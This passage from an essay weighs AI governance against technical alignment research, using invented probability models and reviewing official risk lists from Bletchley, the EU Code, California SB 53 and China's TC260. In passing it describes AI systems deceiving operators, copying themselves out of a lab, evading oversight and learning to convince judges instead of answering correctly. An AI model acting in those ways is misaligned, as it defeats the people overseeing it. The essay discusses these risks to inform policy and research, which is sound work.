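Krueger doubted that commercial incentives would go far enough. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, he described a "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes valuable and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge, although it still makes mistakes and nobody knows how it works. No company would use an AI bookkeeper that is right half the time. If it is right 98 times in 100, a company may hand over its accounts, and the two errors may go unnoticed.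 On this argument, partial progress on alignment can increase the danger for a while, so people need some way to hold back deployment until alignment is good enough to get past the ditch.

Critch put his point more bluntly in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024). He wrote that many AI researchers want a technical field that is sure to help humanity, so that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. "Unfortunately, no such field exists," he said, and he gave technical alignment as an example of a field without that guarantee. An AI that obeys its user can help that user write the code for an unsafe one. Critch had no rule for telling which areas are safe to advance, so as far as he knew, researchers had to model the society around them and how people would apply their results.

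Several readers objected. One said that in Critch's example, things went wrong even though people had aligned the AI successfully, so it wasn't a failure of alignment. Someone who thinks uncontrollable AI is a much bigger danger than obedient AI in the wrong hands can reasonably expect work on obedience to help, without modelling every use. Another thought the claim Critch was attacking was "weakly true", since hardly any human misuse could be as bad as a superintelligence out of control. A third replied that if an AI can't stop a well-meaning user from accidentally destroying the world, its makers have failed at the technical problem, whether or not the AI is obedient. This brings back the broad definition of alignment.

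Critch claims that no technical field is *guaranteed* to help, which seems right. This is weaker than claiming that technical work has no value apart from its setting, and alignment research could still help in most of the settings people are likely to face. How far to discount the research depends on how likely one thinks it is that controllable AI will end up in bad hands. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist moving to a professorship of public policy at Harvard, discounts it heavily. He told Liron Shapira, the host of an interview series, that he would prefer less alignment research. He worries less about a rogue superintelligence causing extinction than about a few companies holding extremely powerful AI while the public grows weaker, so he advocates taxes and regulation. His position is coherent, but it depends on his estimate of the danger from rogue systems, which Yudkowsky and Christiano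 put far higher.

### MIRI's turn to policy

MIRI's later change of strategy complicated the objection about preconditions. At the end of 2020 it reported that the main research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, ranked policy first, public communication second and research third. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The institute would continue some technical work, but had become more doubtful that such work could succeed in time unless policy gave the field more time. Several of its theorists left that year to continue their research independently.

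Others had drawn this conclusion from Yudkowsky's premises. A friend had persuaded one writer on the Effective Altruism Forum to favour governance over technical safety in the short to medium term. The writer noted that pessimists like Yudkowsky complain that there is too little time and no way to get developers to adopt what alignment researchers discover. The writer argued that both are governance problems, and that promising ways of tackling them are easier to picture than a solution to alignment.

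MIRI conceded that governance was urgent. It also gave up Yudkowsky's 2022 forecast that an international halt was out of reach, or at least stopped treating it as decisive. A halt may still have seemed unlikely in 2024, but MIRI was choosing between two unlikely routes, and it had come to think the technical one was hopeless without the political one. Bourgon, who joined MIRI in 2012 and rose through its operations side, discussed nuclear weapons, nuclear power, chemical weapons and the editing of inherited genes on the podcast Clearer Thinking as evidence of whether a technology can be restrained. He also discussed whether resignation is part of the danger. Dafoe had been studying precedents of this sort in 2018.

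The change of course was a smaller concession about how the two fields relate. If governance has to hold the technology back so that researchers can learn to align it, then governance supports alignment, which is how Yudkowsky had always tended to treat it in his writing. If somebody published a reliable and cheap method of alignment tomorrow, three of Dafoe's four catastrophes would still be possible and most of his agenda would remain, but most of MIRI's case for a halt would disappear, because it rests mainly on the danger of misaligned superintelligence.

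The 2024 update said that the halt should last until people understood these systems far better and could keep them out of the hands of malicious or incautious actors. Better alignment would satisfy the first condition. The second would still require secure laboratories, controls on who may use the systems, and somebody with the authority to decide who counts as incautious.

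## Does the broader problem deserve priority?

MIRI put policy first in 2024 because it doubted that technical research could succeed in time without it. That reason would hold whether or not alignment is part of governance. If governance does contain alignment, then governance is the bigger problem, but that does not by itself show that the next grant or researcher should go there.

Governance doesn't deserve priority over alignment just because it is the broader problem. Solving all of governance, alignment included, would be worth at least as much as solving alignment alone, but no donor can fund a solution to all of it. A donor's choice depends on how much the next million dollars would achieve. Disease as a whole is a far bigger problem than malaria, but $3,000 divided among all the world's diseases would probably save nobody. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours estimates in *How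 to choose which world problem to focus on* that programmes such as antimalarial medicine can save a life for around that amount.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists usually compare problems with a framework that Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013, at the project that became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a mathematical form, which appears in EA Forum's *ITN framework* as three ratios:

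- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying importance, tractability and neglectedness cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. The size of a problem affects this result only through importance.

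Extra money may do less good when spent on a larger problem, as some invented figures show. Suppose that solving alignment is worth 1,000 units of good, that the world spends $100 million a year on it, and that doubling the spending would solve 10 per cent of it. Another $1 million raises spending by 1 per cent, solves about 0.1 per cent of the problem and does 1 unit of good. Suppose also that solving governance in the broad sense, which adds war, misuse and inequality, is worth 3,000 units. Diplomats, arms inspectors and police already work on parts of it, so annual spending is $10 billion. If doubling that would also solve 10 per cent, another $1 million does about 0.03 units of good, a thirtieth as much as it does for alignment, although the problem is three times as large. Other figures would reverse the result. In any case, a sensible donor to "governance" would look for the part with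 the highest return rather than spread the money evenly, and that part might be alignment.

The framework suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt argued that returns on a single problem of unknown difficulty should often be roughly logarithmic in expectation. He gave a separate treatment of areas made up of many problems, such as research fields or lobbying for a range of related policies. Alignment is closer to a single problem and governance to an area, so it is harder to say what solving 10 per cent of governance would mean.

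In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of it. The charity adds that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. So a broad definition of governance makes the field look larger, but may well make additional funding for it look less effective.

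80,000 Hours also insists on using the same definition of a problem when judging its scale and its neglectedness, which is easy to get wrong with AI governance. Dafoe wrote in the abstract of his 2018 agenda that the consequences of AI could plausibly dwarf other global concerns, while "scholarly attention to the AI revolution remains negligible". Both statements were reasonable then, but a reader who combines them takes the scale from the whole transition to advanced AI, including great-power war, and the neglectedness from a small academic field. Foreign ministries also try to prevent wars. 80,000 Hours usually counts only the people deliberately working on a problem and allows for everyone else's efforts when judging how solvable it is.

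### Four things that have to go right

As a simple model, suppose a good outcome requires that alignment works, that nobody misuses AI catastrophically, that the great powers avoid war, and that people share the benefits fairly. The probabilities below are invented, and none is conditional on the other three requirements.

| What has to go right | Chance | Gain from 2 more percentage points | Gain from solving it completely |
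|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.5 | 0.0154 | 0.385 |
| No catastrophic misuse | 0.95 | 0.0081 | 0.020 |
| No great-power war | 0.9 | 0.0086 | 0.043 |
| Fair distribution | 0.9 | 0.0086 | 0.043 |

The chance that all four go right is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.385. Raising the chance of alignment to 0.52 adds 0.0154 to that figure. Raising the chance of avoiding war to 0.92 adds only 0.0086, because alignment fails in half of all cases, and then avoiding war does no good. In general, raising one factor increases the overall chance by the size of the raise times the product of the other three factors.

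If the chance of alignment rose to 0.95, work on avoiding war would add more than further work on alignment. Two more points on avoiding war would add 0.0162, while two more on alignment would add 0.0154. The value of work on war would nearly double because peace matters more when alignment is likely. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when both chances are 0.9, and below that it is better to improve the weaker factor.

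In this model, alignment is a precondition for solving all the other problems, as some alignment researchers say, but so is avoiding war. Alignment comes first here only because its chance of success is lowest.

The advantage is also fairly small. Two points on alignment are worth 1.8 times as much as two points on war. On the scale 80,000 Hours uses to score problems, a tenfold difference is two points, so a ratio of 1.8 is about half a point. 80,000 Hours regards a gap of three points or less as more of a close call.

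### How easily each factor moves

The comparison assumes that a point costs the same on every problem. If the same money would buy two points on war but only one on alignment, it is better spent on work on war.

But governance may be harder to influence than alignment. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) points out that a single company or foundation can invest heavily in alignment research by itself. Many other ways of improving the long-term future, such as rules for the use of space or rights for AI systems, need regulation and often international agreement, which means persuading others to act.

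The comparison also depends on the unit of progress. The framework defines tractability as the share of a problem that extra resources solve, not the number of percentage points they add. Cutting the chance of failure by a tenth raises alignment's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.55 and adds 0.038. The same proportional cut raises the chance of avoiding war from 0.9 to 0.91 and adds 0.0043. Measured this way, alignment is nine times as valuable as avoiding war, compared with 1.8 times when both chances rise by the same number of points. The right figure depends on whether equal effort removes equal shares of different problems or adds equal numbers of points, and nobody has measured that for alignment or for war.

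Forethought's researchers analysed the same choice with a two-factor model. They multiply the chance that humanity survives this century without an existential catastrophe by the quality of the future if it does, measured as a share of the value of the best future people could feasibly reach. With illustrative values of 80 per cent for survival and 10 per cent for quality, raising quality by one percentage point is worth 8 times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. The researchers prefer to compare closing 1 per cent of the shortfall in each factor, which makes the improvement in quality worth 36 times as much. According to MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), complete success on survival would add 2 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, while complete success on quality would add 72 per cent.

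In their scheme, misaligned AI mainly threatens survival, while much of what Dafoe calls governance, such as preventing a few people from concentrating power, affects the quality of the future. So the same kind of arithmetic that favoured alignment in the four-factor model now favours other work. The result depends on the 10 per cent figure. If fair distribution in the four-factor model had a value of 0.1 instead of 0.9, raising it by two points would be worth five times as much as raising alignment by two points.

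MacAskill claims only that work on survival and work on the quality of the future are roughly comparable in priority, not that survival should come second. He regards tractability as the strongest argument against his view. Forethought's rough guess is that work on quality is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable. These ranges are so wide that the arithmetic is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for deciding where to send money.

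### When the factors move together

The discussion so far assumes that the factors are independent, which is probably not true. A badly governed world is likely to neglect safety, start wars and share its wealth unfairly all at once. The Windows on Theory post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists massive inequality as one way a few people might come to control a democracy, so unfair distribution of wealth could lead to political catastrophe.

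Forethought shows how much this can matter with an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, and if it survives, its future is 19 per cent as good as it could be. A badly run world has a 38 per cent risk, and its future is 1 per cent as good as it could be. Averaged across the two worlds, the future after survival seems to be 10 per cent as good as it could be. But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe has a 95 per cent chance of being in the badly run world, so the future they saved is on average only 1.9 per cent as good as it could be, about a fifth of the first estimate.

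This lowers the value of alignment work in particular. The worlds where one more alignment researcher prevents disaster may be ones where careless companies came close to it, and the same companies and governments would still be there afterwards. On the other side, Forethought's researchers note that if great intelligence takes surprisingly little computing power, AI takeover is more likely, but a future that avoids it could also be richer. They find the first argument stronger but call the matter debatable.

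The best argument for governance also relies on correlation, because better institutions may improve several factors at once, including alignment. A research project that adds two points to alignment would produce a gain of 0.0154, while a new international body that adds one point to each of the four factors would produce a gain of 0.0207. The body is the better choice only because it also improves alignment. If it added one point to each of the other three factors and nothing to alignment, its gain would be 0.0127, less than the research project's.

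The argument works equally well if alignment and governance are entirely separate fields, because it depends on what the institution does, not on how anyone classifies the problems. A finance ministry that improves both hospitals and schools has a strong claim to funding, though neither medicine nor teaching is a branch of finance.

Several recent proposals use this kind of reasoning. Plan A, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, is a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development so that it takes roughly a decade, make it radically transparent and spread AI widely. He hopes it would allow time to solve alignment, distribute the benefits and keep power out of a few hands. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan's backers think a slower timeline would also soften job losses and give governments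 time to work out policy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a halt mainly because of the danger of misalignment, but adds that a halt would also be effective against many other risks.

These are advocates' hopes, and an institution can also improve one factor while making another worse. If a halt raised the chance of alignment from 0.5 to 0.55, but disputes over cheating lowered the chance of avoiding war from 0.9 to 0.81, the chance of a good outcome would fall slightly, from 0.385 to 0.381. Open Philanthropy raised this kind of concern in 2020, when it worried that well-meant rules might do harm.

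Alignment research has indirect effects too. Systems that reliably refuse to help with a bioweapon reduce misuse, but systems that reliably obey a dictator make his rule harder to end. Anyone who counts all the indirect benefits of governance should also count those of alignment, and subtract the harms from both.

### Substitutes

The four-factor model also assumes that every factor is necessary. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticises Google's April 2025 safety plan for depending on at least eight conditions, because the plan could fail if any one of them did not hold. If each condition independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 per cent of the time. The post recommends plans that work if any one of several things goes right.

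Governance may provide such an alternative. Suppose humanity avoids an AI takeover if either alignment works, which has a probability of 0.5, or governments stop anyone from building dangerous systems, which has a probability of 0.1. The probability that at least one succeeds is then 0.55. Raising the chance of alignment by two percentage points adds 0.018 to that figure, while raising the chance of the government route by the same amount adds 0.010. When either of two things would be enough, an equal gain helps more on the one likelier to succeed, which is the reverse of the rule for necessary factors. A pessimist who gives alignment a chance of 0.05 would therefore rank the government route slightly higher, and much higher if technical work also does little to raise that chance.

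### Drawing the boxes differently

Regrouping the same four factors changes which problem looks biggest. The table below uses the original probabilities and measures each problem's size by the gain from solving it completely.

| Grouping | Size of alignment | Size of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Governance means misuse, war and distribution | 0.385 | 0.115 |
| Governance means all four factors | 0.385 | 0.615 |
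| As in the first row, but with alignment split into three equally hard parts | 0.100 for each part | 0.115 |

Alignment is more than three times the size of governance in the first row and smaller than governance in the other two. Under all three groupings, a project that raises the chance of alignment from 0.50 to 0.52 adds 0.0154, and one that raises the chance of avoiding war from 0.90 to 0.92 adds 0.0086. So the grouping should not affect which project a donor chooses.

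The advice to improve the weakest factor depends on how the factors are grouped. If researchers divide alignment into ten necessary parts of equal difficulty, each has a chance of about 0.93, and avoiding war, at 0.9, becomes the weakest factor. Two points on war now add slightly more than two points on any one part of alignment. But two points on one of the ten parts raise the chance of alignment as a whole by only about one point, so they should take less effort than two points on the whole. The advice works only if the factors are divided so that equal gains take about the same effort.

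Forethought's researchers faced a version of this problem. They measure value by the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe. If a misaligned AI filled space with worthless structures, it might displace aliens who would have used that space well, which would make the difference very negative rather than close to zero. Their definition would then count the takeover as survival with a terrible future, and preventing it would fall into the category of work they wanted to promote. They changed the baseline to avoid winning the argument "simply by reclassifying attempts to prevent AI takeover". Advocates of the nesting claim could take the same care when they compare governance with alignment.

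### What the field's leaders would add

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk, surveyed its attendees. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent. Each could name up to three sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States ranked highest. Technical safety research ranked tenth out of 14, chosen by 15 per cent.

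The organisers also asked about types of risk. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more effort on people using AI to seize power. On misaligned AI, the average answer leaned slightly towards less effort, though those who expected human-level AI by 2032 leaned towards more. One respondent explained that all the issues were extremely important and deserved much more support, so the answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. Someone can therefore consider misalignment among the greatest dangers and still want additional money to go to other problems.

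The survey is weak evidence that they are right. In the comments, one critic estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking on the subject, and noted that the organisers had circulated memos arguing for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. The same critic thought the question was ambiguous, because some people may have voted to expand everything while others assumed that more for one subject meant less for another. The timing may have mattered too, since the field's largest donor had greatly increased its technical grants the year before.

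### Choosing as one person

Dafoe's 2018 agenda deliberately left the choice of research to individuals, and he did not rank research by arguing that governance is the broader problem. He told researchers to prefer questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their abilities and interests. He considered a question more tractable if a researcher can describe a promising, well-defined way to study it, and more likely to be neglected if the answer would not directly and exclusively add to somebody's profit or power.

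By that test for neglect, some alignment work is more neglected than the rest. Companies will pay for research that makes a chatbot follow instructions but have less reason to study whether a future system might deceive its overseers. The same is true of governance, since a firm will pay lawyers to write rules that suit it.

Dafoe's simplest advice to people who had already chosen AI governance was to begin with the questions "that most grab you" and start working furiously. 80,000 Hours, which was advising people who had not yet chosen a field, thinks that choosing a cause this way is a mistake, because the problems that catch people's attention are usually the ones everyone is already discussing. Given their different audiences, the two disagree less than they seem to.

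They agree that a person's abilities matter. 80,000 Hours reports that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median, far more than the 1.8-fold advantage of alignment over war prevention in the four-factor model. A gifted negotiator who would be a mediocre machine-learning researcher should therefore probably negotiate, even if alignment is the weakest factor. A donor has less reason to weigh personal fit, because money can pay for other people's skills. 80,000 Hours adds that people tend to underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they could become about a new problem, so a student's current talents are a less reliable guide than an experienced negotiator's.

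## Since 2023: where official risk lists place alignment

How AI risks are grouped matters more to governments than to donors. The grouping should not change which project is worth a donor's money, but officials attach tests, reports and legal duties to the items on a list. Since 2023, governments and the experts they appointed have drawn up several such lists, most of which include some form of misalignment, usually called "loss of control".

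### Two dangers at Bletchley

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), noted that AI safety had no agreed definition and suggested a very wide one: preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It then limited the agenda mainly to two kinds of risk from the most advanced systems. The first was misuse, for example in biological or cyber-attacks. The second was loss of control, which it tied to alignment because the danger would come from advanced systems that people want to share their values and intentions. It left bias, misinformation and mass automation to national policy and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe.

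In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That phrase is close to Christiano's idea of intent alignment. The signatories said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged but did not require them to be open about how they measured and limited dangerous capabilities.

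Officials had started from a slightly longer list. The UK government (2023) pointed to misuse, social harms and loss of control in a discussion paper published a week earlier. It recorded in its statement as chair that participants had also discussed wider effects on society, but had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability particularly pressing.

### The institutes

Britain and the United States both announced safety institutes around the summit. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the British one the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would begin by testing advanced systems in four areas:

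- Dual-use capabilities, such as the ability to help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon.
- Societal impacts, including bias, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.
- System safety and security, which meant how well the safeguards on a system hold up against people who try to break them.
- Loss of control, where human overseers can no longer effectively constrain a system. Testers would look for the ability to deceive operators, to make copies of itself and to adapt when people try to intervene.

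In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, UK government officials described humanity losing control of AI completely as the "most unlikely but extreme risk".

The institute's founding paper comes closest of the official documents to the claim that technical alignment is part of governance. It describes safety research as a way to develop "the technical tools necessary for effective AI governance", and its examples include methods for checking whether a company complies with regulation. Critch had similarly asked technical researchers in 2020 to anticipate the demands that governing bodies would make. But ministers said that the institute itself was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

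The British institute has since divided the fourth area into smaller ones. Now called the AI Security Institute, it lists seven examples of its research areas. Alignment covers how reliably systems behave as intended. Control covers how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned, and autonomy covers whether systems can evade that oversight. The other four concern cyber misuse, safeguards, human influence and the resilience of society.

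The American institute's announced purpose was to evaluate the most advanced AI models, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK, US, China and EU commit to cooperate on AI* (2023). This does not specify which dangers the evaluators should look for.

### Alignment among the malfunctions

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Three editions have followed: the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. All three sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the two full editions classify loss of control as a malfunction.

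The categories now contain fewer risks. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) lists the malfunctions in the January 2025 edition as reliability, bias and loss of control, and the systemic risks as effects on jobs, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement. The 2026 edition has only reliability and loss of control under malfunctions, and only jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks. It says its scope was narrowed to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI to complement broader work, such as that of a new United Nations panel. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw mentions concentration of power among the subjects covered, but the report has no section on it.

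The 2026 report defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require, all at once, a system capable of undermining control, a propensity to use that capability, and a setting that gives it the chance. Misalignment mainly concerns the propensity. The report calls a system misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. This definition is broader than Christiano's, which concerns only what the operator wants.

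They describe two ways for misalignment to arise, which roughly match outer and inner alignment failures. In an experiment that illustrates the first, feedback from human judges made AI systems better at convincing the judges that answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

On this account, alignment is one of several places to intervene. A government that cannot tell whether a system is aligned can still limit what the system can access, for instance by keeping it away from power grids, denying it cloud computing accounts or not allowing it to move money. On the same account, competition may push companies to relax these limits. The limits are also less reliable as a system becomes better at evading them, so they reduce the need for alignment but do not remove it.

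### One name for several dangers

"Loss of control" and misalignment overlap only partly. The grocery assistant that hides substitutions from a family is misaligned, but the family can still cancel the service, so nobody has lost control. Control could also be lost without misalignment, if a person instructs an AI system to escape it out of malice or a belief that people should have less power over machines. The 2026 report includes this possibility. It also separates "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine their overseers, from a "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that their control fades. It covers scenarios like the passive kind partly in its section on human autonomy, so it classes what Kulveit and colleagues called gradual disempowerment as a systemic risk and an AI takeover as a malfunction.

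Official definitions also differ over whose loss of control counts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that humans can direct, modify and shut down is nearly what Soares and Yudkowsky called corrigible. *California SB 53* (2025) uses a narrower phrase, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

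If an employee tells a model to copy itself out of the laboratory and the model keeps obeying that employee, it has evaded its developer's control by California's wording. By the 2026 report's definition, the case doesn't count, because someone still controls the model. The European definition is harder to apply, since one human can still shut the model down but the company can't. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, says more generally that decision-makers have no shared, usable understanding of the term, although it appears in laws and company policies.

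Officials who list research topics instead of dangers divide alignment in yet another way. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists "loss-of-control risk assessment" as one of five topics under risk assessment. It puts defining a system's purpose and verifying that it works as specified, which are also parts of the alignment problem, under a separate heading on building trustworthy systems.

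### Lists that carry duties

The strongest duties are in the European Code, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives companies one way to comply with their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting said they had assumed this meant about 5 to 15 companies.

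The chapter names four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. "Systemic" has a different meaning here than in Bengio's international report. The AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so the chapter lists loss of control as a systemic risk, while the international report classes it as a malfunction.

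A company that signs has to treat loss of control as a risk of each such model, even if it thinks the danger is remote. It writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It has to set measurable tiers of risk in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the company has to take steps such as holding back or withdrawing the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. It also has to send the EU's AI Office a report before it puts the model on the market.

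Alignment itself has a smaller place in this procedure than loss of control. An appendix lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as separate tendencies that may be sources of risk. But companies must define the tiers by a model's capabilities, while including its tendencies is optional. A company could therefore base its limits on whether a model can copy itself, with no threshold for whether it tends to. Capabilities are easier to measure, and a model that can't escape won't, whatever its tendencies. The approach gets weaker once models can escape, because someone then has to show that they won't.

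California's law, enacted in September 2025, works mainly through disclosure. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or evasion of control. The definition doesn't mention alignment. Because legislators classified incidents by what the model does rather than why, the last two categories could cover a misaligned model or one that a criminal had set loose.

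Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing these risks and follow it. They must also summarise their assessments when they release a model, and report to the state's Office of Emergency Services on risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Any developer of a frontier model has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. If a model escaped control and killed 40 people, the developer would have to report it, even though the deaths would fall short of the threshold for a catastrophe. A model's deception of its developer to subvert monitoring can also count as an incident before anyone is hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

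### China's division by origin

China's standards committee TC260 instead classifies risks by where they come from. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2024, has two overarching categories, risks inherent in the technology and risks from its application, according to DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024). Alignment could fit in either category, since the flaw is in the model and the harm comes from using it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* proposes addressing the risks with both technological and managerial measures.

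The committee issued version 2.0 in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find that it shows growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. The revision also makes specific technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. As recommendations, they belong with the Bletchley text rather than the European or Californian rules, though a standards body's recommendations can shape later standards.

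### Against the scheme of 2019

Most of the lists fit the three categories that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed in 2019, though they fit two of the categories better than the third. China's list divides risks by origin, which cuts across all three.

| List | Misuse | Accident | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, frontier risks (2023) | Intentional misuse | Issues of control relating to alignment | None |
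| British institute's first tests (2023) | Dual-use capabilities; safety and security | Loss of control | Societal impacts, in part |
| International report (2025) | Malicious use | Reliability, bias, loss of control | Six systemic risks |
| International report (2026) | Malicious use | Reliability, loss of control | Jobs, human autonomy |
| EU Code, specified risks (2025) | Weapons, cyber offence, manipulation | Loss of control | None |
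| California SB 53 (2025) | Expert help with weapons | Evading control; unsupervised attacks and crimes | None |

The table makes the entries in its third column look more alike than they are. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main examples of structural risk were nuclear deterrence and the pressure that makes firms cut corners. The international report's systemic risks are instead the effects of using AI widely, and copyright infringement has little to do with either example. The 2026 report does discuss competition between developers, but as an obstacle to managing risk. Treating competition this way is arguably closer to the 2019 article than a third category would be, since Clarke and Whittlestone had argued that structure is a way of looking at every risk.

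### Did the Oxford writers influence the lists?

The division of risks into misuse and accidents is poor evidence of influence. Zwetsloot and Dafoe already treated it as the usual division in 2019, when they criticized it, so later officials could have taken it from many sources.

The legal texts also name other sources for their lists. According to the European Code, its drafters took account of "international approaches", as the AI Act required. California's legislators credit a state working group on frontier models. They also write of risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", a pair of terms also used in Bengio's report, which suggests the vocabulary came from there, directly or through the working group.

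The evidence about people is stronger. The title page of the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lists Markus Anderljung and Bengio among the chairs and vice-chairs. Anderljung is the researcher from the Centre for the Governance of AI who defended the broad category to Pongo in 2020. Sam Manning, from the same centre, was in the writing group for the 2026 international report, and the centre was one of about 30 civil society organisations that reviewed it. Dafoe, Anderljung and Whittlestone were among about 70 informal reviewers.

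This shows that people from the Oxford circle had a voice, but hardly that the lists reflect their framing. Reviewers of the 2026 edition can't have supplied categories that were already in the 2024 interim report. The 2026 edition also dropped market concentration as a topic, even though its writing group included Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who had written on AI-enabled coups, and Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Anderljung helped lead the drafting of a Code whose specified risks include none of the structural ones, probably largely because the AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers only risks specific to the most capable models.

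Alignment researchers have a comparable claim. Christiano sat on the expert panel for the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), the discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, and the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about human intent resembles his definition of alignment. But the panel only commented on the draft, and "intent" is a common word, so the resemblance may not reflect his influence.

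### Structural harms and shared benefits

Few duties cover structural harms, and the European Code goes furthest in setting them. It lists concentration of power, economic security and democratic processes among the examples that companies must draw on when they identify risks. A company has to consider these risks, but can set one aside if it judges that the risk does not depend on the model's advanced capabilities or would not have a significant effect on the European market. It cannot set aside loss of control in this way. For a structural risk that stays on its list, the company may also use other criteria if measurable tiers are unsuitable.

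California's threshold excludes structural harm almost by definition. If AI put a million people out of work over ten years, or left one company in charge of most of the economy, there would be no single incident to report. The British institute did include societal impacts in its testing, which made them a task for the state rather than an obligation on developers.

Official texts mostly just mention the sharing of benefits. At Bletchley, governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build up their own AI capacity. TC260 put "shared benefits" in the heading of one of its principles, though the text under it covers international cooperation and exchanging good practice. Chinese regulators went further when they released the 2025 revision, saying it would help all of humanity benefit from AI, in the statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance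 Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. None of these texts sets an amount, a recipient or a date, which O'Keefe and colleagues had tried to do with the Windfall Clause. The most concrete step is in the Californian law, which sets up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute but doesn't require developers to contribute to it.

Governments could also deal with such matters outside their safety lists. Competition authorities, tax offices and labour ministries have powers over monopoly, profits and jobs that no AI safety institute has, and the British officials who planned the summit deliberately left wider harms to others. The lists therefore can't settle whether governments neglect these problems, but they do show that officials who adopted alignment as a concern did not adopt the rest of Dafoe's 2018 agenda. Great-power war, one of his four sources of catastrophe,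 is not a category in any of the lists in the table, though governments have foreign ministries and armies to deal with it.

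## 2025–2026: who pays for, checks and enforces alignment

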